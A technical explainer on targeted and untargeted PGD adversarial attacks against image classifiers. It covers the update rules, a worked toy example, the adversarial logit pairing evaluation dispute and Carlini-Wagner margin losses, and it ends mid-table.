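# Targeted and untargeted PGD attacks under an l-infinity budget: how attack utility is defined and matched

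## How projected gradient descent attacks an image, with and without a target class

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, and the standard way to search for the alteration is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the pixel values in many small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error. After every step, it brings any pixel that has moved beyond a fixed limit back to that limit. An untargeted PGD attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted one succeeds only if the network gives a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog.

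Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers who test a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities before they report any number. PGD assumes white-box access, the level of knowledge most favourable to the attacker. The attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how its output changes with every pixel. The attacker's capability is defined by a limit on how much the image can be changed.

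### Pixels, logits and loss

An image can be written as a vector x in [0,1]^n, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Researchers loosely call each of these values a pixel.

The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logits h_1(x), …, h_K(x), and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

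p_k(x) = exp(h_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x))

The cross-entropy loss for class k is the negative logarithm of that class's probability:

L(x, k) = −log p_k(x) = −h_k(x) + log Σ_j exp(h_j(x))

The loss L(x, k) is near zero when the network is almost certain of class k, and it grows without limit as p_k approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower L(x, y), where y is the true class, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts x.

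The attacker wants the model to make an error, but an error is a yes-or-no outcome that gives PGD no gradient to follow, so the attack uses cross-entropy instead. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call such a substitute a surrogate loss in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. The main alternative to cross-entropy is the difference between two logits.

### The ball, the sign step and the clip

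The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around x contains every x' with |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i. This ball is a box, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values by ε at once. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour value, so ε = 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels.

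Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original argument for this measure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image can't represent differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer because of them. Experiments, theirs included, soon used far bigger budgets, to which the argument doesn't apply. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are well defined.

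Now take a small step inside the box. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i rises. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

Suppose no |δ_i| may exceed s. The terms of the sum do not affect one another, so the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately, raising it by s where g_i is positive and lowering it by s where g_i is negative. The best step is therefore δ = s · sign(g), which gains s · Σ_i |g_i|. Pixels with weak gradients move as far as pixels with strong ones, because the budget limits only the largest change. Under a limit on straight-line (l2) distance, the best step would instead be along g itself. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) derives the steps for a family of such limits from one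 formula.

For a linear score w·x, the approximation is exact. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, derive a gain of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that if the average absolute weight is m, the gain is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the largest change stays at ε. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255, the gain is about 96m, from a change few people would notice.

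Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single sign step of length ε. FGSM assumes that the gradient at x stays the same across the whole box, but in a deep network it often changes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead took many short steps and recomputed the gradient at each one.

A series of short steps can take the image outside the box, so projection replaces any point outside with the nearest point inside. This is easy to compute because squared distance is a sum over pixels and the box limits each pixel separately. Any value outside its interval moves to the nearer end, and the rest stay unchanged. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid. Together, these conditions give pixel i the interval from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε), and projection clips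 each pixel to its interval.

### The algorithm and its settings

With cross-entropy as the attack objective, the untargeted version runs as follows.

1. Set x' to the clean image, or to a random point in the box around it.
2. Compute the gradient of L(x', y) with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every pixel to its interval.
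5. Repeat from 2 until the attack has taken T steps.
6. Start again from a new random point, as many times as the computing budget allows, and keep the most damaging image.

The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), though strictly it is gradient ascent. Kurakin and colleagues' version started from the clean image and is also called the Basic Iterative Method or I-FGSM, as in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Carlini and colleagues regard it as nearly identical to PGD apart from PGD's random start.

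Researchers in 2026 still use the algorithm in much the same form. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets α = 2.5ε/T, so the steps together cover 2.5ε. Opposite faces of the box are 2ε apart, so the attack can reach any part of the box from any starting point. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε with three restarts and describes PGD as a strong first-order benchmark.

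The number of steps can make a large difference to measured robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attacked 42 image networks at one fixed ε, with five restarts each, first with 10 steps and then with 100. The increase in steps lowered robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, by 27.7 percentage points on the network ViT-B/16, but by only 1.7 on a network of the same architecture trained by another method, DINO. Comparing the two at 10 steps would therefore greatly overstate the first network's relative robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack succeeds more often. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

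### Two updates

The targeted attack changes steps 2 and 3. It uses the loss on the target class t, and it goes down instead of up.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | any class other than y | class t only |
| Problem inside the box | maximise L(x', y) | minimise L(x', t) |
| Update | x' ← clip(x' + α · sign(∇L(x', y))) | x' ← clip(x' − α · sign(∇L(x', t))) |
| Pushes on | the true class's probability, downwards | the target class's probability, upwards |

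Helland and VanHoudnos write both as one update, with α positive for the untargeted attack and negative for the targeted one. The two are not opposites, though, because the label changes along with the sign. The difference is easiest to see in the logits. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives the untargeted direction, before the sign function, as

∇L(x, y) = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇h_k − ∇h_y)

and the targeted direction as

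−∇L(x, t) = Σ_{k≠t} p_k (∇h_t − ∇h_k)

The untargeted attack raises all the wrong logits relative to the true one, weighting each by its current probability, so the most probable wrong class usually gets most of the weight. The targeted attack raises the target logit relative to all the others, with most of the weight on whichever other class is currently most probable. At the start that is usually the true class y, but another class can take its place during the attack.

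Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image. They added a target because the ImageNet photograph collection has so many closely related classes that an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another, a mistake they called uninteresting.

### Two steps by hand

A classifier with four pixels and three classes is small enough to follow on paper. Its logits are linear, with these weights:

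| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true class, y) | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (target, t) | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −2.5 |

The clean image is x = (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.95). Its logits are 2.05, 1.50 and 0.45, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.11, so the classifier classifies it correctly. Both attacks start from the clean image, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06.

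For the untargeted attack, the gradient of L(x, 1) is (−0.63, 0.99, 0.19, 0.55), with signs (−, +, +, +). The first step lowers pixel 1 by 0.06 and raises the others by 0.06. This would put pixel 4 at 1.01, above the valid range, so the clip returns it to 1.00. The signs are the same at the second step, which would bring the total change in each of the first three pixels to 0.12, so the clip cuts these changes back to 0.10.

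For the targeted attack, the direction is (3.63, 2.01, −4.19, 1.45), with signs (+, +, −, +) at both steps. It moves pixels 2 and 4 the same way as the untargeted attack, and pixels 1 and 3 the opposite way.

| | Pixels | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.95) | 2.05 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Untargeted, step 1 | (0.44, 0.56, 0.56, 1.00) | 2.00 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 1 |
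| Untargeted, step 2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.60, 1.00) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Targeted, step 1 | (0.56, 0.56, 0.44, 1.00) | 1.88 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Targeted, step 2 | (0.60, 0.60, 0.40, 1.00) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1 |

On the same image, with the same budget and number of steps, the untargeted attack succeeds and the targeted attack fails. More steps would not help the targeted attack, because the sign step is exact for a linear classifier and no point in this box puts class 3 ahead of class 1. The targeted attack would need an ε just above 0.15, while the untargeted attack needs one just above 0.07.

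The targeted attack changed its logit gap more than the untargeted attack did, but class 3 still trailed the true class because it had started further behind. The targeted attack raised h_3 − h_1 by 1.10, from −1.60 to −0.50, while the untargeted attack raised h_2 − h_1 by 0.75, from −0.55 to 0.20. Although the untargeted attack's only objective is to make the true class less probable, it lowered that class's logit, h_1, by only 0.05, and nearly all of its gain came from raising h_2. The targeted attack lowered h_1 by 0.25.

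### How PGD became the standard test

PGD owes its prominence to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues wanted to train networks that resist attack, so they needed an attack strong enough that its failure would be evidence of robustness. They framed training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the point in each image's box where the loss is highest, and the outer problem is to choose weights that make this highest loss as low as possible. Training on attacked images in this way is called adversarial training.

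A deep network's loss has many local maxima, and PGD may stop at any of them, so the inner problem looked intractable. To compare these maxima, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on several images, from 100,000 random starting points each, until the loss levelled off. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would find much higher maxima than PGD, and that a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks.

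The tests used adversarially trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The first row gives clean accuracy, and the other rows give robust accuracy.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step (FGSM) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, fewer steps | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
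| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| Targeted PGD, 40 steps | 92.7% | – |

A standard CIFAR-10 network of the same design had 95.2% accuracy on clean images but only 3.5% under the 20-step attack. A third network, trained only on FGSM images, had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. The third network's results are the paper's strongest argument for the longer attack, since a one-step test would have made a network with no resistance to PGD look robust.

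The evidence for the conjecture about first-order attacks is weaker. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where PGD does not find them. Nearly equal losses also do not guarantee the same classification, because a small difference in loss can move an image across the decision boundary. The measured robust accuracy of their own MNIST network fell by almost four points when the attack went from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts. Gowal and colleagues later lowered it to 88.21% by tuning the settings of ordinary PGD. The original figure was therefore close, at least for that network, but it was an upper bound, as is any robust accuracy measured by searching for adversarial examples.

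### Equal in what?

In the MNIST results, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 92.7%, slightly lower than the 93.2% under the untargeted attack with the same number of steps and one start. This is surprising because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Carlini and colleagues explain that the untargeted goal is easier in theory, but in practice a search aimed at one class sometimes finds an error that the general search misses. They advise trying both attacks.

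Targeted attacks can also do much worse than untargeted ones. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports 1,000-step PGD attacks on a network that kept 53.04% accuracy against the untargeted attack, 74.56% against attacks targeting a random class and 79.50% against attacks targeting the least likely class. The paper concludes that targeted attacks are weaker, and they were by its measure, the share of images still classified correctly. The ranking can differ if strength is measured by how far an attack moves the logits. In the four-pixel example, the targeted attack moved the logits further than the untargeted attack did, but only the untargeted attack changed the classifier's answer.

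The two attacks often run under different conditions. SecML-Torch's current tutorial, *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, runs the untargeted attack with ε = 0.1 and 5 steps, and the targeted one with ε = 0.2 and 10 steps. With the library's own implementation, both succeed on all five test images. This is fine for demonstrating the code, but it doesn't show that the two goals are equally hard, because the targeted attack had twice the budget and twice the steps.

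Another approach is to stop each attack as soon as it succeeds and compare how much it changed the image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *PGD-Imp*, using the network ResNet-50. Both versions of their attack succeeded on every image, with an average l2 distance of 0.89 for the untargeted attack and 1.42 for the targeted one. The targeted attack would be expected to need a larger change, but the two runs used different sets of images, so the size of the gap may partly reflect that difference.

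In these designs, researchers either fix the budget and the steps and measure the success rate, or fix success and measure the size of the change. A researcher could also fix the attack utility, which is how far the attack moves the logits, and compare the perturbations that achieve it. To compare two attacks fairly when they differ in their goal or effect, a researcher has to decide which of these quantities must be equal.

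## Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet: one budget, two goals, different verdicts

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains a network with a penalty for differences between its logits on a clean image and on an attacked copy. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that an ALP network kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Four months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ALP network and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Both ALP figures come from targeted attacks with ε = 16/255, but the attacks used different numbers of steps, and the two groups disagreed about what a targeted test can prove about a defence.

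### The defence and the claim

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give x and x' the same label. Kannan and colleagues argued that this leaves out something useful, namely that x' is a copy of one particular image and not just another member of its class. ALP adds this information as a second term in the training loss. For a batch of m images, training minimises

J + λ · (1/m) Σ_i D(h(x_i), h(x'_i))

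Here J is the classification loss, h(x) is the vector of logits, D is a squared-difference penalty and λ sets its weight. If D were zero everywhere in the box, no attack could move any logit, whatever its goal. But training pairs the logits only at points that the training attack finds, so a weak training attack can leave the rest of the box unprotected.

Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Training took about six days on just over 50 GPUs. They then tried eight attacks, each aimed at either a random class or the least likely one, and reported accuracy under the most damaging one. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class has one of the five highest logits.

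| Training | Top-1 accuracy under attack | Top-5 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Best earlier defence | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

The attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move at most 20/255 in total. That is enough to get from the clean image to any face of the box, but the box is 32/255 wide, so an attack that starts near the wrong face can't reach the opposite one. Even an attack that starts from the clean image can make up for few steps in the wrong direction.

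### Why they chose targeted attacks

Kannan and colleagues took their choice of goal from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had just broken six of nine new defences completely and a seventh partly. Athalye and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they gave each of 1,000 images a random target class. They considered targeted success a more meaningful measure, especially on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had used targets in 2016 because of the same worry, that an untargeted attack may only swap one dog breed for a similar one.

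This is a good argument, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ in details that most people would miss. For a photograph of one breed, the class with the next-highest logit is often another breed, only slightly behind, and an untargeted attack only has to close that gap. Networks confuse similar classes even without an attack. The standard Inception v3 that Athalye and colleagues used ranked the true class first on 78.0% of clean images and in the top five on 93.9%, so it already placed the true class second to fifth on about 16% of images. An untargeted score counts such a mistake as heavily as calling a dog an airplane. A low score could therefore mean that an attacker can make the network output any class they choose, or only that the network can't distinguish similar classes, such as two kinds of husky.

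There was also a practical reason to use targeted attacks at this budget. In Kannan and colleagues' tests, a model adversarially trained with PGD kept only 3.9% accuracy under targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks, which are easier, would probably have left even less, and researchers can't rank defences that all score near zero.

Their measure didn't quite match the argument, though. They used targeted attacks but counted how many images the network still classified correctly. If an attack aimed at "airplane" made the network mistake one breed for another, it missed its target but still lowered the reported accuracy. Such mistakes are less likely with targeted attacks, which don't optimize for them, but only the target success rate excludes them entirely.

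### The re-evaluation

Engstrom and colleagues started from the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released, which ran 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 significantly lowered the accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

| Evaluation at ε = 16/255 | Goal | Most steps | Accuracy | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
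| Kannan and colleagues | random or least likely class | 10 | 27.9% | not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues | random class | 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | any wrong class | 1,000 | 0.1% | – |

The targeted attack almost always produced the target class. Only about 0.8% of images were classified as something other than the true or target class, so confusion between similar breeds can't explain the result.

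Engstrom and colleagues also varied ε from 0 to 16/255 for both goals and compared the ALP network with a standard one. At the full budget both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, but the attack needed more steps on the ALP network. In plots of the loss around individual images, the ALP network's surface was sometimes bumpier, with lower loss close to the clean image, which may explain the extra steps. Logit pairing had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them, so a 10-step attack can easily make the network look more robust than it is.

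The re-evaluation's one real weakness is that it tested a different network. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from unreleased networks. According to the notes with the re-evaluation code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the attacked network was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures, whereas the 27.9% belongs to an Inception v3. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also point out, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, that the released network had learned its classes from clean images only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. The 0.6% therefore refutes the robustness of the released network and makes the 27.9% hard to trust, but it isn't a new measurement of the Inception v3.

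### More steps or a different goal?

Under targeted attacks, accuracy fell 27.3 points, from 27.9% to 0.6%, but this drop combines the effects of more attack steps and a different network. Switching from a targeted to an untargeted attack, with the network and number of steps fixed, lowered accuracy by another 0.5 points, so the change of goal accounts for almost none of the total drop.

That half-point gap is weak evidence of how much the goal matters in general, because accuracy was already down to 0.6% and could hardly fall further. The gap can be large on a network with some real robustness. *Guided Adversarial Attack* reports one of more than 20 points.

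Mosbach and colleagues give cleaner evidence on the steps because they varied the attack's settings on a single network. They used another ALP network released by Kannan and colleagues, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset of 200 classes. The budget was again 16/255, and the figures are accuracy under attack.

| PGD settings | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 2/255, one start | 31.8% | 38.3% |
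| 400 steps of 4/255, one start | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts | 3.6% | 4.2% |

With random targets, the stronger settings lowered accuracy by 28.2 points. The choice of target changed accuracy by 6.5 points under the weakest settings and 0.6 under the strongest. The step size and the number of steps changed together, so these runs don't separate their effects, but the restarts alone lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 3.6%.

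The same thing happened with untargeted attacks. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing, a method from Kannan and colleagues' paper that penalises large logits and needs less computation. The network kept 70.6% accuracy under a 40-step attack, but only 5.0% under an attack with 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts. The same change lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that PGD with default settings can be misleading, and recommended searching over step sizes and step counts as well as using many restarts.

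On Tiny ImageNet, they found that adding logit pairing to adversarial training on batches of half clean and half attacked images raised accuracy under the strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When every training image was attacked, the gain shrank to 0.2 points, from 16.3% to 16.5%. They could not tell whether the gains reflected real robustness or only a loss surface on which PGD still got stuck. Both gains are far smaller than the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues had reported for the pairing term.

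By the end of 2018, one defence had held up against attacks with many more steps. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added blocks that smooth a network's internal features and trained the network on 30-step PGD attacks. They kept the ALP protocol, with random targets and ε = 16/255, but ran the attack for up to 2,000 steps. Accuracy fell from 55.7% at 10 steps to 45.5% at 100 and 42.6% at 2,000, with little change over the last thousand steps.

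A network of the same design without the smoothing blocks kept 52.5% accuracy at 10 attack steps and 39.2% at 2,000. Most of the robustness therefore came from plain adversarial training, which had scored 3.9% in Kannan and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different networks and implementations, so it's hard to say which difference mattered, but the low baseline clearly made logit pairing look more necessary than it was.

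The number of attack steps is no longer a serious objection to Xie and colleagues' result, but the attacker's goal still is. All their white-box tests used random targets, so 42.6% is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

### What a targeted result implies

For an image with true class y, let A_k be the set of points in its box that the network assigns to class k. A targeted attack succeeds if it finds a point in A_t. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds a point in any A_k with k ≠ y, which includes A_t, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success on the same image and within the same budget.

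To reach the target class t, an attack must raise the logit h_t(x') above h_k(x') for every other class k, which on ImageNet means satisfying 999 inequalities at once. An untargeted attack only has to stop the network from predicting the true class y, and the single inequality h_t(x') > h_y(x') is enough for that.

It follows that

untargeted robust accuracy ≤ 1 − targeted success rate

for any choice of targets, provided both sides refer to the same images. Engstrom and colleagues' 98.6% target success thus capped the network's untargeted robust accuracy at 1.4% before they ran a single untargeted attack. Counting the images that ended in a third class lowers the cap to 0.6%, and the untargeted run lowered it to 0.1%.

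A failed targeted attack does not imply that an untargeted attack would fail. If an attack fails to reach t, A_t may be empty, or the search may have been too weak to find a point in it. Even if A_t is empty, the image could still be misclassified as one of the 998 other wrong classes. Resisting only targeted attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than resisting untargeted attacks, even though a successful targeted attack is a stronger result than a successful untargeted one.

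Engstrom and colleagues objected to the ALP evaluation, arguing that the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet was meant for people testing attacks, not for adversarial training or for showing that a defence is secure. Athalye co-wrote both the advice and the re-evaluation, so he was well placed to say what the advice meant. The final version of *Obfuscated Gradients*, from the same summer, adds that showing robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder task for a defender. Kannan and colleagues had worked from the earlier version.

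Robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, but not necessarily the more useful one. A defence that stops an attacker from making a model label dogs as airplanes could be worth having even if the model still confuses breeds. Its designers would have to limit their claim to targeted attacks, and random targets are not a worst case even for that claim. A real attacker may have several target classes that would serve its purpose, and can pick the easiest.

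### The choice of target

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on which class the attacker chooses. In a hypothetical example, an attacker takes 1,000 images that a network classifies correctly and attacks them three times with the same budget and number of steps.

| Target | Images that reach the target | Images that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up (second-highest logit on the clean image) | 620 | 38.0% |
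| Random wrong class | 240 | 76.0% |
| Least likely class | 90 | 91.0% |

A researcher could correctly report that this network resists either 91% or 38% of attacks. The runner-up class is usually the easiest target because its logit starts closest to the top class's logit, as in the four-pixel classifier.

The right count for an untargeted verdict is the number of images on which at least one attack succeeded. Suppose the runner-up attack failed on 35 images where another attack succeeded. The total is then 655 images, so the network's untargeted robust accuracy is at most 34.5%. Running a targeted attack for every wrong class, as the MultiTargeted method does, could lower this bound further.

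Random targets are rarely near-duplicates of the true class. If a breed has five close relatives among the 999 wrong classes, a random draw picks one of them about once in 200 images. Kannan and colleagues wanted this, but it also means their evaluation rarely tested the confusions that an untargeted attacker would try first.

The least likely class is not always the hardest target, at least as measured by accuracy, and training seems to be part of the reason. Mosbach and colleagues compared two Tiny ImageNet networks trained on half-clean batches, one with untargeted attacks and one with attacks on the least likely class. Under their strongest settings, the network trained on untargeted attacks had 17.9% accuracy against random targets and 15.5% against least likely ones. The network trained on least likely targets had 9.4% and 13.3%, so it did better against the kind of target it was trained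 on. Kannan and colleagues had used targeted attacks for both training and testing, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues had also objected to targeted training because it no longer maximizes the loss on the true class. Mosbach and colleagues took their own results as confirmation that untargeted training works better. Their networks trained on half clean and half attacked images support this, but those trained only on attacked images don't. In that second group, untargeted training gave 12.5% accuracy against random-target attacks, and least-likely training gave 16.3%. However, the untargeted network had learned poorly in general, with 19.6% accuracy on clean images compared with 41.2% for the least-likely one, so neither comparison establishes which kind of training is better.

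### Which goal researchers use now

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* has authors from both sides of the dispute, with Kurakin and Goodfellow from one and Athalye from the other. They ask researchers to try both goals and to state which one they used. They also hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the conditions set by the defence's designers. Under this rule, the targeted result refuted the released ALP network, because Kannan and colleagues had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks. The untargeted 0.1% is useful to know but does not refute their claim.

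Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring each image by the worst result that any attack achieves on it, which lets targeted and untargeted runs contribute to a single untargeted score. AutoAttack, now the standard test, works this way. It is a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as an untargeted version of PGD, a targeted version of PGD, a targeted search for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

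Recent evaluations of ImageNet defences mostly use this untargeted score. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 21 defended ImageNet networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both AutoAttack and 100-step PGD, at ε = 4/255. Studies of attacks still often report the two goals separately. *OTI* (2026) does this for adversarial images made on one network and tested on others, where targeted success is harder to achieve.

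The attack's goal does not always change the result, even on robust networks. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared gradient-free untargeted attacks with versions steered towards one wrong class on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and found no significant difference in success rates. On one of the networks, the untargeted attack failed on 22 of 50 images and each steered version failed on 21, and they were nearly the same images. On most images, the attacks either succeeded within 100 iterations or never did, so a better direction could have helped on only a few. With only 50 images, though, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

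The budget has also changed. The 30 robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the ALP dispute, so untargeted scores on ImageNet are no longer all near zero. The objection about dog breeds still applies to these scores.

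## Carlini and Wagner's logit margin as the thing to maximise

Defensive distillation, like logit pairing after it, scored well because attacks were poor at finding adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues published the defence in 2016, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then broke it on every image they tested. Their main change was to replace cross-entropy with a difference between two logits, an objective that many PGD attacks now use.

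### How defensive distillation removed the gradient

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T:

p_k(x) = exp(h_k(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x)/T)

The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its probabilities for each training image, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for a handwritten digit. The defender then trains the second network at the same temperature with these probabilities as its labels, and sets T back to 1 before using it. The softer labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

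The attacks failed because of a side effect of the temperature. Training pushes the correct class's probability towards 1, and because the softmax divides the logits by T, the network has to make them about T times larger to reach that probability. When T returns to 1, the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

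Large logits shrink the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, which weights each wrong class k by its probability p_k. These weights sum to 1 − p_y, where y is the true class. With two classes, if the true class's logit is larger by Δ, the sum is 1/(1 + exp(Δ)).

| Lead of the true class | Probability left for the wrong class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |
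| 200 | about 10^−87 |

When the true logit leads by 20, the wrong class's probability is about 2 in a billion, and the gradient is smaller in proportion. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't hurt PGD under an l-infinity budget, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. But in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.999999998 rounds to 1, so the computed weight on the true logit, p_y − 1, is exactly zero, and the step depends only on the wrong class's logit. Beyond a lead of about 104, the wrong class's probability rounds to zero too, and the image stops changing. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify these rounding errors as an important reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

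Multiplying all the logits of the four-pixel classifier by 200 shows the effect. Its prediction stays the same for every image, but the true class's lead on the clean image grows from 0.55 to 110. The computed cross-entropy gradient is now zero, so untargeted PGD, which succeeded in two steps before, never leaves the clean image. The gradient of h_2 − h_1 changes from (−3, 2, 2, 1) to (−600, 400, 400, 200). Its signs stay the same, so PGD on this difference takes the same two steps as before and succeeds.

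The weights in targeted cross-entropy, by contrast, add up to 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 when the network is confident in the true class, so the exact gradient fades only after the target has become the top class. Yu and colleagues derive the same difference between the targeted and untargeted losses. Distillation nevertheless stopped targeted attacks as well, because the target's probability rounded to zero before the attack took its logarithm. Software that computes the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this.

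Carlini and Wagner's first fix, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), kept the softmax but divided the logits by T before applying it. With this division and small changes to an attack by Papernot and colleagues that alters only a few pixels, the targeted success rate on distilled networks was 96.4%, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. The same division did not make the fast gradient sign method effective, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. Vanishing gradients therefore do not fully explain why one-step attacks fail on these networks.

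### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest perturbation that makes the network answer t. That condition gives no gradient, so they looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and minimised

‖x' − x‖ + c · f(x')

The constant c sets how much weight the attack's success gets relative to the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST cases, with 20 rounds of search for c and 10,000 descent steps in each round. The table gives their results for l2 distance. A superscript plus means negative values count as zero.

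| Function to minimise | Average size, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_1: cross-entropy on t | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
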